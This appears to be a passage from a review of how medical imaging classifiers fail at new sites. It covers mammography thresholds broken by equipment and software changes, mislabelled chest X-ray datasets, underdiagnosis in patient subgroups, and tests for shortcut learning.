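This correction assumes that the disease looks the same in both places. That may be false if a hospital's pneumonia classifier is used in a family doctor's surgery, where pneumonia is rarer and milder. Sensitivity would probably fall as well, and adjusting for the disease rate would not restore it.

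### New mammography machines and software

Breast screening provides some of the clearest evidence on the effects of changing equipment, because screening programmes repeat the same examination at many sites. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* explains that manufacturers use different detectors and process images differently. Two machines can therefore produce different pictures of the same breast.

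In the Grampian region of Scotland, researchers tested Mia, a commercial program made up of several deep networks, on mammograms of 55,916 women screened between 2016 and 2019. At the manufacturer's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it usually scored women with cancer higher than women without it, but the threshold was far too low for images from these machines.

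The manufacturer then calculated a new threshold from local images, which revealed that a software update had also affected Mia's results. Four of the five mammography machines had received the update during the study. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the update and from 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards. Mia itself had not changed, and the update had little effect on the human readers. With separate thresholds for the old and new software, Mia recalled 13.0% of women and flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening. Its recall rate was still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%.

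Sharma et al. (2023), working with Mia's manufacturer, concluded that the program had potential across different equipment and countries. The Scottish results are consistent with this, since Mia could still distinguish cancers from healthy breasts, but they show that a hospital cannot assume a threshold will work on its own machines.

A newer system had the same problem. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested Google's mammography program on 115,973 examinations from the National Health Service (NHS) in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). The program recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic model and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. They then ran it on new patients at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, without letting it influence care. Its thresholds had been set using images taken around 2016, and it at first recalled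 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

After about two weeks, Kelly and colleagues raised the thresholds, and the program's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Their target was to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, who now recalled 4.7% at both services. At the second service, the program was still 5.3 points above the first reader. The AUC was 0.98 both before and during the live test, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the high recall rates.

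An unsuitable threshold can also cause missed cancers. Schurz and colleagues tested three mammography programs on images from GE and Philips machines. When they set the thresholds on GE images and applied them to Philips images, the false positive rate rose by 63% to 442%, depending on the program. When they did the reverse, false positives fell, but the programs also detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers. Missed cancers are more dangerous than false positives, and a clinic could overlook them because fewer false alarms look like an improvement.

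In a Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one threshold to a program's scores for 22,673 mammograms. The program flagged 23.5% of Siemens images, 22.7% of GE images and only 5.0% of Philips images. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machine. Schurz and colleagues' three programs, by contrast, tended to score Philips images higher than GE images. Because there is no general rule for correcting a manufacturer's images, a hospital needs to test each combination of program and machine.

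### Retinal screening in Thailand

Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) report in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* that Google's program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, had an AUC of 0.99 on two test datasets but performed worse in 11 rural clinics in Thailand. They suggest that the clinics may have had older imaging software, but offer no evidence for this. Differences in cameras, patients or the conditions in which nurses took the photographs could also explain a decline.

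### Alzheimer's classifiers in memory clinics

Research cohorts usually compare people who clearly have Alzheimer's disease with healthy volunteers. Memory clinics see people worried about their memory, many of whom have mild or ambiguous symptoms. In *Cross-cohort generalizability of deep and conventional machine learning for MRI-based diagnosis*, Bron, Klein and colleagues (2021) tested how this difference affects an SVM and a CNN. They trained both on the same North American research cohort, then applied them without retraining to patients from eight Dutch university hospitals.

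Both classifiers received maps of grey matter. Software made these maps by aligning each brain with a common template and estimating the amount of grey matter at every point. The first task was to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from people without dementia. The second was to predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking that falls short of dementia, would later develop it.

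| Task | Classifier | AUC in the research cohort | AUC in the Dutch hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | SVM | 0.940 | 0.896 |
| Diagnosis | CNN | 0.933 | 0.876 |
| Prediction | SVM | 0.756 | 0.665 |
| Prediction | CNN | 0.742 | 0.702 |

The SVM lost slightly less performance than the CNN in diagnosis and more in prediction. The prediction task included only 139 Dutch patients, and the difference between the classifiers on that task was not significant. The experiment gives no reason to think that either type generally loses less performance at new hospitals.

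Preparing the images made a clearer difference. On nearly unprocessed scans from the research cohort, the SVM's AUC was only 0.801 and the CNN's was 0.898, so the CNN could partly make up for the missing grey matter measurements. In the Dutch hospitals, both models diagnosed Alzheimer's disease significantly better from grey matter maps than from nearly unprocessed scans. Preparation can therefore help CNNs as well as SVMs, although CNN designs have improved since 2021 and may now need less of it.

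Bron and colleagues had fairly similar cohorts, which probably kept the losses in accuracy small. Some CNNs have lost much more. *Machine-learning models for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis using neuroimaging data* describes one that was 98% accurate on the research dataset it was trained on and 67% accurate on another. It classified single brain slices, so slices from the same patient may have appeared in both the training and test data and inflated the first figure. A newer network, *ConvNeXt–KAN* (2026), which chose among four stages of disease, was 94.5% accurate on its own dataset and 61.6% accurate on 292 outside images.

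### How the same shift affects different classifiers

For a linear SVM, the effect of a uniform change in the measurements is easy to calculate. If a new scanner adds the same amounts, d, to every patient's list of measurements, the score becomes

f(x + d) = β·x + β₀ + β·d = f(x) + β·d

When a new scanner shifts the features of every image by the same amount, a linear SVM's scores also all shift equally, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the old threshold is wrong. In an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, the ranking can change because an image's similarities to different support vectors change by different amounts. In a CNN, sharper pixels pass through many filters and ReLU steps, and the scores of two patients may move in different directions.

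Cai and colleagues tested how a software update affected classifiers, including an SVM, that used measurements of breast lump stiffness. The software measured stiffness from the speed of a wave passing through the lump. In the same 385 patients, the first measurement averaged 2.95 metres per second with the old software and 4.80 with the new. Among the models trained on data from the old software, the AUC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for logistic regression and from 0.872 to 0.934 for a model made of decision trees. It fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for a model that fits bent lines to the data.

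The new software was designed to separate harmless lumps from cancers more clearly, which makes the improvement less surprising. The SVM's probabilities were already unreliable on the outside patients with the old software, and Cai and colleagues left the SVM out of the comparison between versions. They did not test a CNN. Their results show that classifiers trained on the same measurements can respond to an update in opposite ways, but not how an SVM and a CNN would compare.

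### Harmonising the measurements

Harmonisation tries to remove scanner differences before the classifier runs. De Vos and colleagues used a common method called ComBat on brain measurements from four Dutch memory clinics. It assumes that each site shifts a measurement by a fixed amount and stretches or shrinks its spread. In simplified form, the corrected value is

x_corrected = (x − m − g) / s + m

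where m is the value expected for a patient of that age, sex and diagnosis, g is the site's shift and s is its stretch. If the expected value is 10 and the scanner adds 2 and doubles the spread, a reading of 16 becomes (16 − 10 − 2)/2 + 10 = 12. ComBat estimates g and s from all the patients at a site, and it steadies the estimates by borrowing information from other measurements.

ComBat removed the visible differences between the four clinics. De Vos and colleagues could not use it between the clinics and the Austrian hospital that had supplied the training data, because the two groups of patients had different diagnoses and were scanned on different machines. ComBat could not have separated the effects of diagnosis from those of the scanner. The age correction in the previous section had a similar limitation.

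De Vos and colleagues' best models used measurements of brain anatomy. Their AUC fell from 0.94 in the training data to 0.85 for separating Alzheimer's patients from people with memory complaints at the clinics. For models using diffusion MRI, which measures the movement of water in the brain and differed most between sites, the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.71. The researchers could not say how much of either loss came from scanners and how much from milder disease. They had also given ComBat the clinic patients' diagnoses, which a doctor would not yet have for a new patient. This may have made the clinic results look slightly too good.

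A hospital using a CNN could in principle make images from different machines more alike by processing all the raw data in the same way. But the NHS breast screening programme does not routinely keep unprocessed images because of the storage cost, so it could not easily do this for past examinations.

### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration changes a classifier's threshold or scores without retraining it. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023, *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*) developed a recalibration method that needs no diagnoses for images from the new scanner. It matches scores from the new scanner to scores from an old one by rank. If the top 5% of scores start at 0.40 on the old scanner and at 0.60 on the new one, the method converts a new score of 0.60 to 0.40. It converts scores at all other ranks in the same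 way.

One study tested a method that matches a CNN's scores on a new scanner to its scores on the original one. The CNN's threshold gave equal sensitivity and specificity on mammograms from a Hologic machine. On machines from three other manufacturers, the AUC changed little, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted. On the worst affected machine, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test, was only 0.30. Matching the scores raised it to 0.65. The method also quickly restored the balance after a simulated software update that sharpened the images. About 250 cases from the new scanner were enough, which a busy screening site could collect in days.

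Matching a program's new scores to its old ones fails if the disease rate has changed. Suppose a hospital moves a program from screening, where 1% of women have cancer, to a clinic for women with breast lumps, where 10% do. If the program flagged 5% of women in screening, matching the scores makes it flag 5% in the clinic too, so it can find at most half of the cancers. Roschewitz and colleagues warn against using the method automatically when the cause of a shift is unknown.

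Adjusting a threshold to reach a target recall rate has the same weakness. A lower recall rate saves women from unnecessary tests, but it does not show how many cancers the new threshold misses. Kelly and colleagues had to use the recall rate in London because they did not yet know which women would develop cancer.

Using confirmed diagnoses avoids this problem but requires far more patients. For the study in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each centre to choose a threshold. In Grampian, Mia's manufacturer received images from 200 women with confirmed cancer, and later 35 more because few cancers had been found since the software update. Screening found cancer in about eight in 1,000 women there, so collecting 200 cancers would take around 25,000 examinations. That is well over a year's work for that service,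 and the software could change again during that time.

The patients used for recalibration must also resemble those the program will serve. When Schurz and colleagues set thresholds using only women in their forties and applied those thresholds to all ages, false positives rose by 130% to 232%.

Changing a program's threshold cannot fix a poor ranking of images. Blum and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of their three machines, which reduced the share of flagged images from 18.6% to 12.7% overall. Sensitivity on the Philips machine rose from 66% to 77%, still below the radiologists' 94%. The 77% may be too high, because they chose the thresholds on the same images they used for testing, and it is imprecise, because there were only 35 cancers. They still reasonably conclude that some programs should not be used on some machines.

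### Retraining on new images

If a classifier ranks patients less accurately on images from a new setting, developers can retrain it on examples from that setting. Kelly and colleagues expect that changing thresholds will correct for moderate shifts, but that large changes in imaging may require retraining.

*A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Performance fell by 10% to 25% when researchers tested classifiers on new populations. The most common remedies were transfer learning, which continues training on images from the new setting, and domain adaptation, which trains a network to treat images from both settings alike. These remedies improved performance by only 5% to 15%, and the reviewers found little external validation of the gains. The studies covered different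 diseases and used different measures, so the ranges are only a rough guide to what a hospital should expect.

Developers may also lack suitable images. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) broke down a dataset of about 40,000 mammography examinations by software version. One older Hologic version accounted for 45.8% of them. The versions before and after the Scottish update accounted for 1.8% and 2.5%, so a network using this dataset would be trained on few examples of either.

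Accurate labels also take time. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months to count cancers that both the program and the radiologists had missed. A developer would have to wait more than three years for equally complete labels on images from a machine installed today, and would then need to set a new threshold for the retrained network.

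## Wrong labels and patient groups hidden by the average

Developers use labels to train and test classifiers, but many labels in the large public collections of chest X-rays are wrong. A classifier trained on wrong labels can learn to miss disease, and a good classifier can look bad when tested against them. Even when every label is right, average performance across all patients can hide poor performance in one group.

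### Where labels come from

The largest chest X-ray collections get their labels by text mining. A program searches the radiologist's original report for words such as "pneumonia" to infer whether the patient had it. Negations often cause mistakes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows a report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which the program labelled as pneumonia. Most of these programs also give one label to a whole examination, so a frontal X-ray may be labelled with a finding visible only in the side view.

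A single reader who labels the images directly avoids these errors but adds personal ones, some of which a panel can correct. For VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection described in *Beyond the First Read* (2025), three radiologists independently marked each training image and five agreed on the labels of each test image. Panels are expensive, and a panel that sees only the image lacks the patient's history. For cancer, a biopsy is usually better evidence than any reading of the image. But doctors take biopsies only from patients they already suspect of having cancer, so a collection with biopsy labels contains few of the cancers that nobody noticed. The biopsy needle can also miss the tumour.

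### Audits of chest X-ray labels

Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 X-rays from each of two American collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Each radiologist agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels. For pneumonia, agreement was 40% and 45% in MIMIC-CXR, and 15% and 35% in CheXpert. For X-rays labelled "no finding", it was between 75% and 85%.

These figures are not error rates for the whole collections, because the sample had 20 images from each of six categories and most X-rays in practice show none of the five diseases. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. Still, text mining was clearly a large part of the problem. At least one radiologist disputed the labels of 70 CheXpert images, and the original reports supported the correction for 64 of them.

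A report and an image can support different labels, so better text mining would not solve every labeling problem. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists labeled 650 X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports, and labeled the reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Of the 794 positive labels from the images, 469 (59%) were negative in the report labels. Of the 618 positive labels from the reports, 245 (40%) were negative in the image labels.

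Neither the labels from reports nor the labels from images can be taken as the truth. The radiologists agreed closely on what the reports meant, with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.94 for four common findings (kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance). On the images, kappa was only 0.15 for atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, and 0.67 for fluid around the lung. The senior radiologist thought that many mismatches arose because the image readers had no clinical history. A doctor who knows the patient has a fever may write "consolidation", a sign of pneumonia, where a reader with only the image would write "opacity".

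The choice of labels can change which classifier ranks highest. Fytas and colleagues ranked networks trained first on images and reports together and then on the diagnostic task. For atelectasis, the rankings based on image labels and on report labels had a correlation of only about 0.21.

### A perfect classifier with 80% sensitivity

Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show disease. Twenty of these are wrongly labeled healthy, and 20 healthy X-rays are wrongly labeled diseased, so there are still 100 positive labels. A perfect classifier flags the 100 X-rays that show disease, but only 80 of them have a positive label, so its measured sensitivity is 80%. A classifier that repeats every labeling error gets a perfect score.

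| Classifier | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | True sensitivity | True specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right about the patient | 80% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Always agrees with the labels | 100% | 100% | 80% | 97.8% |

A real classifier could come close to the results in the second row only if the wrong labels followed some pattern in the images, such as a faint form of the disease that radiologists rarely mention. If the errors were purely random, no classifier could predict them in new patients, and all measured results would be too low.

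### What wrong labels do in training

In an SVM, a mislabelled X-ray usually becomes a support vector, and C limits its influence. With a C of 0.1, it can change the score of even an identical new X-ray by at most 0.1. With a C of 100 and a narrow kernel, training can give it enough weight that the SVM misclassifies new X-rays very similar to it.

Many mislabelled cases together can move the boundary even when C is low. In the earlier example, 30 X-rays with pneumonia and 20 without have practically identical measurements. With correct labels, the SVM classifies them all as pneumonia. If six of the pneumonia cases are mislabelled as negative, it trains on 24 positive and 26 negative labels. The total penalty is then 48 for a score of −1 and 52 for a score of +1, so the SVM classifies them all as not having pneumonia. If four of the healthy patients are also mislabelled as positive, there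 are 28 positive and 22 negative labels, and the SVM again classifies them all as pneumonia. Errors in one direction therefore do more damage than errors that partly cancel out, and they do the most damage where the classes overlap.

A CNN can memorise wrong labels one by one, because an image changes the weights more in training the further the output is from its label. Once the network gives X-rays with pneumonia a 95% probability of pneumonia, one wrongly labelled "healthy" has 19 times the effect of a correctly labelled one (0.95 against 0.05). The network can fit that label by learning a detail found only in that image, perhaps the position of a wire. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, note that large networks often reach almost zero error on their training data, which means they have fitted the wrong labels too.

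Stopping training early limits memorisation but does not remove the effect of the label errors. With the error rates in the table and a very large training set, an ideal network would give a patient who certainly has the disease a probability of 80%, because 80% of such patients have a positive label. If the errors are random, the network would still rank patients correctly, but a threshold of 50% would flag only those whose true probability of disease is above 61%.

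### Subgroups hidden by the average

Labels are also often too coarse. "Hip fracture" covers both a bone broken in two and a hairline crack, and a network can detect hip fractures well overall while missing one kind. Pneumothorax without a chest drain, discussed earlier, was another such hidden subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find others.

One method is to label the subtypes in the test set. Oakden-Rayner did this for the Australian hip fracture network mentioned earlier. Its sensitivity was 98.1% overall, but 90.0% for subtle fractures and 91.1% for "cervical" ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. These percentages imply that cervical fractures accounted for about seven of the 12 misses, though they made up only 13% of the 643 cases. The same method revealed a problem with the labels in MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal".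 In MURA, 92% of fractures were labelled abnormal, but only 60% of cases of worn joints were. A CNN trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for worn joints, which are also harder to see. The method can find problems only in subtypes that somebody thought to list.

A radiologist can also look through the network's mistakes for a pattern, which is how the problem with the drains was found. This takes less labelling and can reveal something unexpected, but a rare subgroup may contribute too few mistakes for anyone to notice.

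The third is clustering. A program groups the test images with a given diagnosis by how similar their values are in the network's last layers, then compares the groups' error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the group with many errors had a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few. In MURA, clustering barely separated the subtypes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a likely reason for such failures. Training tends to reduce differences between images in these values when the differences don't help predict the label, so images with a subtle technical fault may have almost the same values as normal ones.

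Searching many groups will also turn up some bad results by chance. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) shuffled patients' recorded race so that no real differences remained. A test that treated every X-ray as independent still found a "significant" difference in false positive rates 52% of the time. When they resampled patients instead of images, this fell to 5%, the rate expected by chance.

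### Underdiagnosis in under-served groups

Many hospital records include age, sex and race, so errors in these subgroups stay hidden only if nobody checks for them. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained CNNs on three American collections, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in total. They measured how often the networks gave "no finding" for patients whose labels showed disease.

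In MIMIC-CXR, the network missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, so the network was biased towards calling them healthy rather than simply being less accurate for them. In the NIH collection, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates of missed disease, although the over-80 group was very small.

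Rafferty and Rajan's results fit poorly with the explanation they favour, that networks do worse on groups with few training images. In the Spanish collection PadChest, women were 53% of the patients, but their AUC was 0.913, compared with 0.958 for men. Patients over 65 were 63% of the collection, but their AUC was 0.824, compared with 0.966 for those aged 40 to 64. Older patients may be harder to diagnose from an X-ray because they often have several conditions at once.

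### Race in images

A network that is not given patients' race can still treat racial groups differently, because it can infer race from the image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues studied this ability in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes an early version of the work, which found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan, including at new hospitals. Human experts cannot do this. The networks succeeded even with images so degraded that experts could not tell they were medical images, and neither age nor tissue density explained the result. No single region of the image was responsible, so there is no obvious area to crop out.

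The finding does not hold equally for all scans. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, but race much less well. Their predictions of race apparently relied on other characteristics that differed between the racial groups.

As with scanners, a network that can recognise race does not necessarily use it for diagnosis. To test when this ability matters, Jones and Glocker relabelled 25% of the diseased patients in one group as "healthy", trained networks on the changed labels and tested them on the original ones. They did this for 11 combinations of image collection and patient group. Where a network could not easily tell the groups apart, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the network applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group to both. Where it could, accuracy tended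 to fall in the mislabelled group and mostly did not fall in the other. On chest X-rays, networks easily distinguished white from non-white patients, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.95. If doctors underdiagnose one group, a network trained on their reports can therefore learn to underdiagnose only that group.

### How much of the gap comes from the classifier

Wrong labels can also make a classifier seem to miss more disease in one group than in another when it does not. Suppose two groups each have 100 diseased patients and 900 healthy ones, and 10 healthy patients in the first group and 40 in the second are wrongly labelled as ill. A perfect classifier would appear to miss 9% of disease in the first group (10 of 110) and 29% in the second (40 of 140). Labelling diseased patients as healthy can hide a real difference. If doctors labelled 40 of the 100 diseased patients in the second group as healthy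 and the classifier missed the same 40, the test would count all 40 as correct.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledged that their labels might already contain the bias of the doctors who wrote the reports. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) argued that differences between groups in disease rates and label quality make results on underdiagnosis hard to interpret. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) disagrees about labels, at least for CheXpert, because radiologists were not disproportionately uncertain about any group. That is weak evidence, since a radiologist can be wrong without expressing any uncertainty.

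Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers in two hospitals to find out whether the networks ranked some groups' X-rays less accurately or whether one threshold worked differently across groups. No classifier had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups within either hospital. But the false positive rate differed significantly between groups in 107 classifiers at one hospital, typically by 12 per 100 healthy X-rays, and in 54 at the other, typically by 6. Groups with fewer false positives tended to have more missed disease. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the typical classifier found disease in 50% of Hispanic patients who had it, with a false positive rate of 13%, and in 70% of white patients who had it, with a false positive rate of 28%.

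This suggests that much of the racial gap comes from the threshold. Pooling the hospitals had made the networks look worse, with AUC differing significantly between racial groups in 40 of the 117 classifiers. However, the test could have missed smaller real differences, since at the first hospital a gap in AUC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant. The labels also came from text mining, and the study cannot rule out that they were less accurate for some groups. The threshold explanation does not extend to age, because AUC differed significantly between age groups within hospitals in 64 classifiers.

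### Fairness corrections at new hospitals

Setting a separate threshold for each group could even out the missed diagnoses. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that the right threshold is hard to estimate for small groups, that overlapping groups require many more thresholds, and that race is partly a social category without clear boundaries. A hospital may not need to use race, however. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting thresholds according to whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back.

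Other methods retrain the network to treat groups alike, often by removing information about race or sex from its internal values. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested corrections on X-rays, skin photographs and eye images, including six chest X-ray collections from around the world. Networks that were fair on the kind of data used to correct them were not always fair on new collections.

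Jones and Glocker's analysis helps explain why. They proved that, if new patients resemble the training patients, removing group information that the network would have used must also remove information that helps predict the label. The method can help only if the link between group and label is false and disappears where the hospital uses the classifier. Whether it helps depends on what causes the link. One group may have less accurate labels, may be scanned at a later stage of disease, or may really have the disease more often. A correction designed for the first cause can do harm at a hospital where the third applies, and the images alone do not show which cause is present.

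## Tests that expose a hidden fault before use

A hospital can run some tests with only the finished program and its own patients' images. Other tests need the classifier's internal values or its training data, which usually only the developer has. External validation is a sensible first test because it can reveal many kinds of fault at once. Narrower tests can then help find the cause.

### External validation

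Before external validation on another hospital's patients, the developer fixes the classifier, its threshold and the image preparation, because adjusting any of them afterwards would turn the outside images into tuning data. The hospital includes consecutive patients from the department that would use the program, rather than a selection of clear cases, and doctors establish each diagnosis without seeing the program's output. Besides the AUC, the hospital needs calibration and the sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold, because a program can rank cases well even when its threshold fails, as happened in the Scottish breast screening study.

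The test has to be large. By the rule of thumb given earlier, estimating sensitivity to within 5 percentage points requires 400 patients with the disease. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, the test needs about 4,000 X-rays.

*Mask of Truth* trained CNNs on X-rays from the Spanish collection PadChest and tested them on 22,004 X-rays from the American NIH collection. For fluid around the lungs, the AUC was at least 0.85 on Spanish test images and 0.72 on the American ones. On the American images, it was 0.62 for pneumonia and 0.56 for pneumothorax. A drop like this shows that the classifier is not ready for the new hospital, but different scanners, patients, labels or shortcuts could have caused it. A good result is not conclusive either, as the chest drain example showed.

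### Results by subgroup

Tests are most informative when they group images by both diagnosis and a suspected confounder. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a CNN to find breast cancer that had spread, using microscope images from two hospitals with different staining colours. They chose the images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer from the other. The network was 99% accurate on validation images with the same pattern, where a program that recognised only the hospital would have scored 98%. On a test set with equal numbers of images from all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, the network was 55.3% accurate overall and 9.2% accurate in the worst group.

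Developers can also select test patients so that the link between confounder and disease is reversed. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained CNNs to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays, 95% of which showed either a man with fluid or a woman without it. The average AUC was 0.79 both on the ordinary test set and on one in which sex and diagnosis were unrelated. It fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when most test patients with fluid were women and most without it were men. Removing the link from a test set may therefore not reveal how much a classifier depends on it.

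Both tests require someone to have recorded the confounder, and the rare combinations may contain very few patients. Delzer and Bender's validation set had two images in each rare group, so a single image changed that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points.

### A classifier that predicts the scanner

A developer can train a second classifier to predict the hospital, scanner or sex from the diagnostic network's internal values, and count the diagnoses for each scanner. These checks can show that a shortcut is available, but not that the network uses it.

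*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compared two CNNs, one trained on X-rays in which sex almost perfectly predicted fluid around the lungs and the other on balanced data. A simple classifier could predict sex from the internal values of both networks, with AUCs of 0.924 and 0.909, but the network trained on balanced data was much more accurate in its worst group.

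A low AUC is only partly reassuring, because the second classifier may be too simple to detect information that remains. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to erase background information from a network that identified birds in photographs. Afterwards, a linear classifier could barely detect the background from the treated layer (AUC 0.59), but a more flexible one still could (AUC above 0.98).

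### Masking the diseased region

If a classifier can still diagnose a lung disease when the lungs are hidden, it may be using something irrelevant. *Mask of Truth* tested this on 93,203 X-rays and five conditions by training separate CNNs on whole images, images with the lungs blanked out, and images showing only the lungs. Each kind of mask had two versions, one following the exact outline of the lungs and the other a rectangle around them, which also covers the heart.

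CNNs trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed had an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 and 0.72. The edges of the images therefore contained more information about the diagnosis than those three facts. A CNN trained on whole images might not use the edges, but the CNNs trained that way also did better with the lungs removed than with the lungs alone. Given only the exact outline of the lungs, their results for pneumonia, fluid and partly collapsed lungs were close to guessing or worse.

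Some of this can be explained without a fault in the CNNs. Fluid collects around the lungs and an enlarged heart lies between them, so blanking out the exact outline of the lungs leaves real evidence visible. CNNs trained on whole images had also never processed blanked ones, which could by itself lower their accuracy. The results with the rectangle removed are harder to explain without a fault.

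A radiology resident with five years' experience tried the same task on 75 of the X-rays. The resident found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions in the 30 X-rays without lungs. Both were in images missing only the exact outline of the lungs, and one was an enlarged heart that was still in view. This supports the idea that the CNNs used features a radiologist would not. The comparison is rough because the resident had to name each condition, while an AUC measures only ranking. There was also only one reader, who found even whole X-rays difficult without knowing the direction of the beam.

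The CNNs trained without the rectangle had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 on the American X-rays. They may have learned shortcuts that don't carry over to another hospital, but the American images were also unmasked, unlike the training images. CNNs trained on the lungs alone did little better, at 0.53 to 0.60.

The same researchers trained CNNs to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on 1,345 eye photographs. Doctors look for it in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.68 on whole photographs and 0.78 on the disc alone. It fell to 0.58 when the disc was hidden, and to 0.44 when a rectangle around the disc was hidden too. These results suggest that the CNNs used the right region, but hiding the disc could not reveal whether they relied on the size of the visible area. Doctors judge the size of the hollow in the disc relative to the whole disc, and the disc's size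 alone is not a sign of glaucoma. When the researchers enlarged the visible area in only one of the two groups, healthy or glaucoma, the AUC of the disc-only CNNs reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement because they responded to the size of that area.

An SVM that works on measurements needs a different version of the test. The developer can move the outline to healthy tissue beside the lesion, measure the same features there and run the SVM again. If it still separates the patients well, the measurements probably contain information about something other than the lesion.

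### Adding or removing a suspected shortcut

The most direct evidence comes from changing only one feature of an image, as in the earlier experiments with ink beside moles and swapped X-ray markers. A hospital could add its marker to 200 X-rays of patients without pneumonia and count how many scores rise above the model's pneumonia threshold. It could then repeat the test with a plain patch of the same size in the same spot, to separate the effect of the marker from the effect of editing the image. If 40 scores rise above the threshold with the marker but only 3 with the patch, the marker itself probably caused most of the false alarms.

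Testing on altered images can expose a fault that doesn't show up on clean ones. Müller and Berens trained CNNs to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, after adding a faint filter to most of the training scans that showed the disease. On test scans without the filter, the average AUC was 0.99, so external validation at a hospital with clean scans would have missed the fault. The AUC fell to 0.92 when they applied the filter to half the test scans regardless of diagnosis, and to 0.74 when they applied it mostly to healthy ones.

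Editing an image works best for objects with clear edges. A patient's sex or a scanner's noise cannot be cut out of an X-ray, and image generators that try to change them may also alter signs of disease. If the score hardly changes after an edit, the classifier may still rely on a different shortcut that nobody tested.

### Finding shortcuts that nobody has named

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) makes a heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps. One group might highlight the lungs and another the corner where a marker appears. Delzer and Bender found that it worked consistently only on artificial pictures of coloured squares. In one version of the tissue images, it failed to separate the two hospitals' staining colours and instead picked out a few images partly covered by a black bar. The bar appeared only in healthy tissue, so a model could have used it as a shortcut, but it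 was not the shortcut they needed to correct. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable results, so they had to draw the groups by hand.

Reveal2Revise, which Pahde and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes this kind of search part of a repeated cycle. The developer looks for unusual groups of explanations, labels the images that contain the suspected shortcut and marks where it appears. The developer then corrects and retests the network, and repeats the process if the network still depends on the shortcut. The cycle can only correct shortcuts that the search finds, so SpRAy's failures matter here too.

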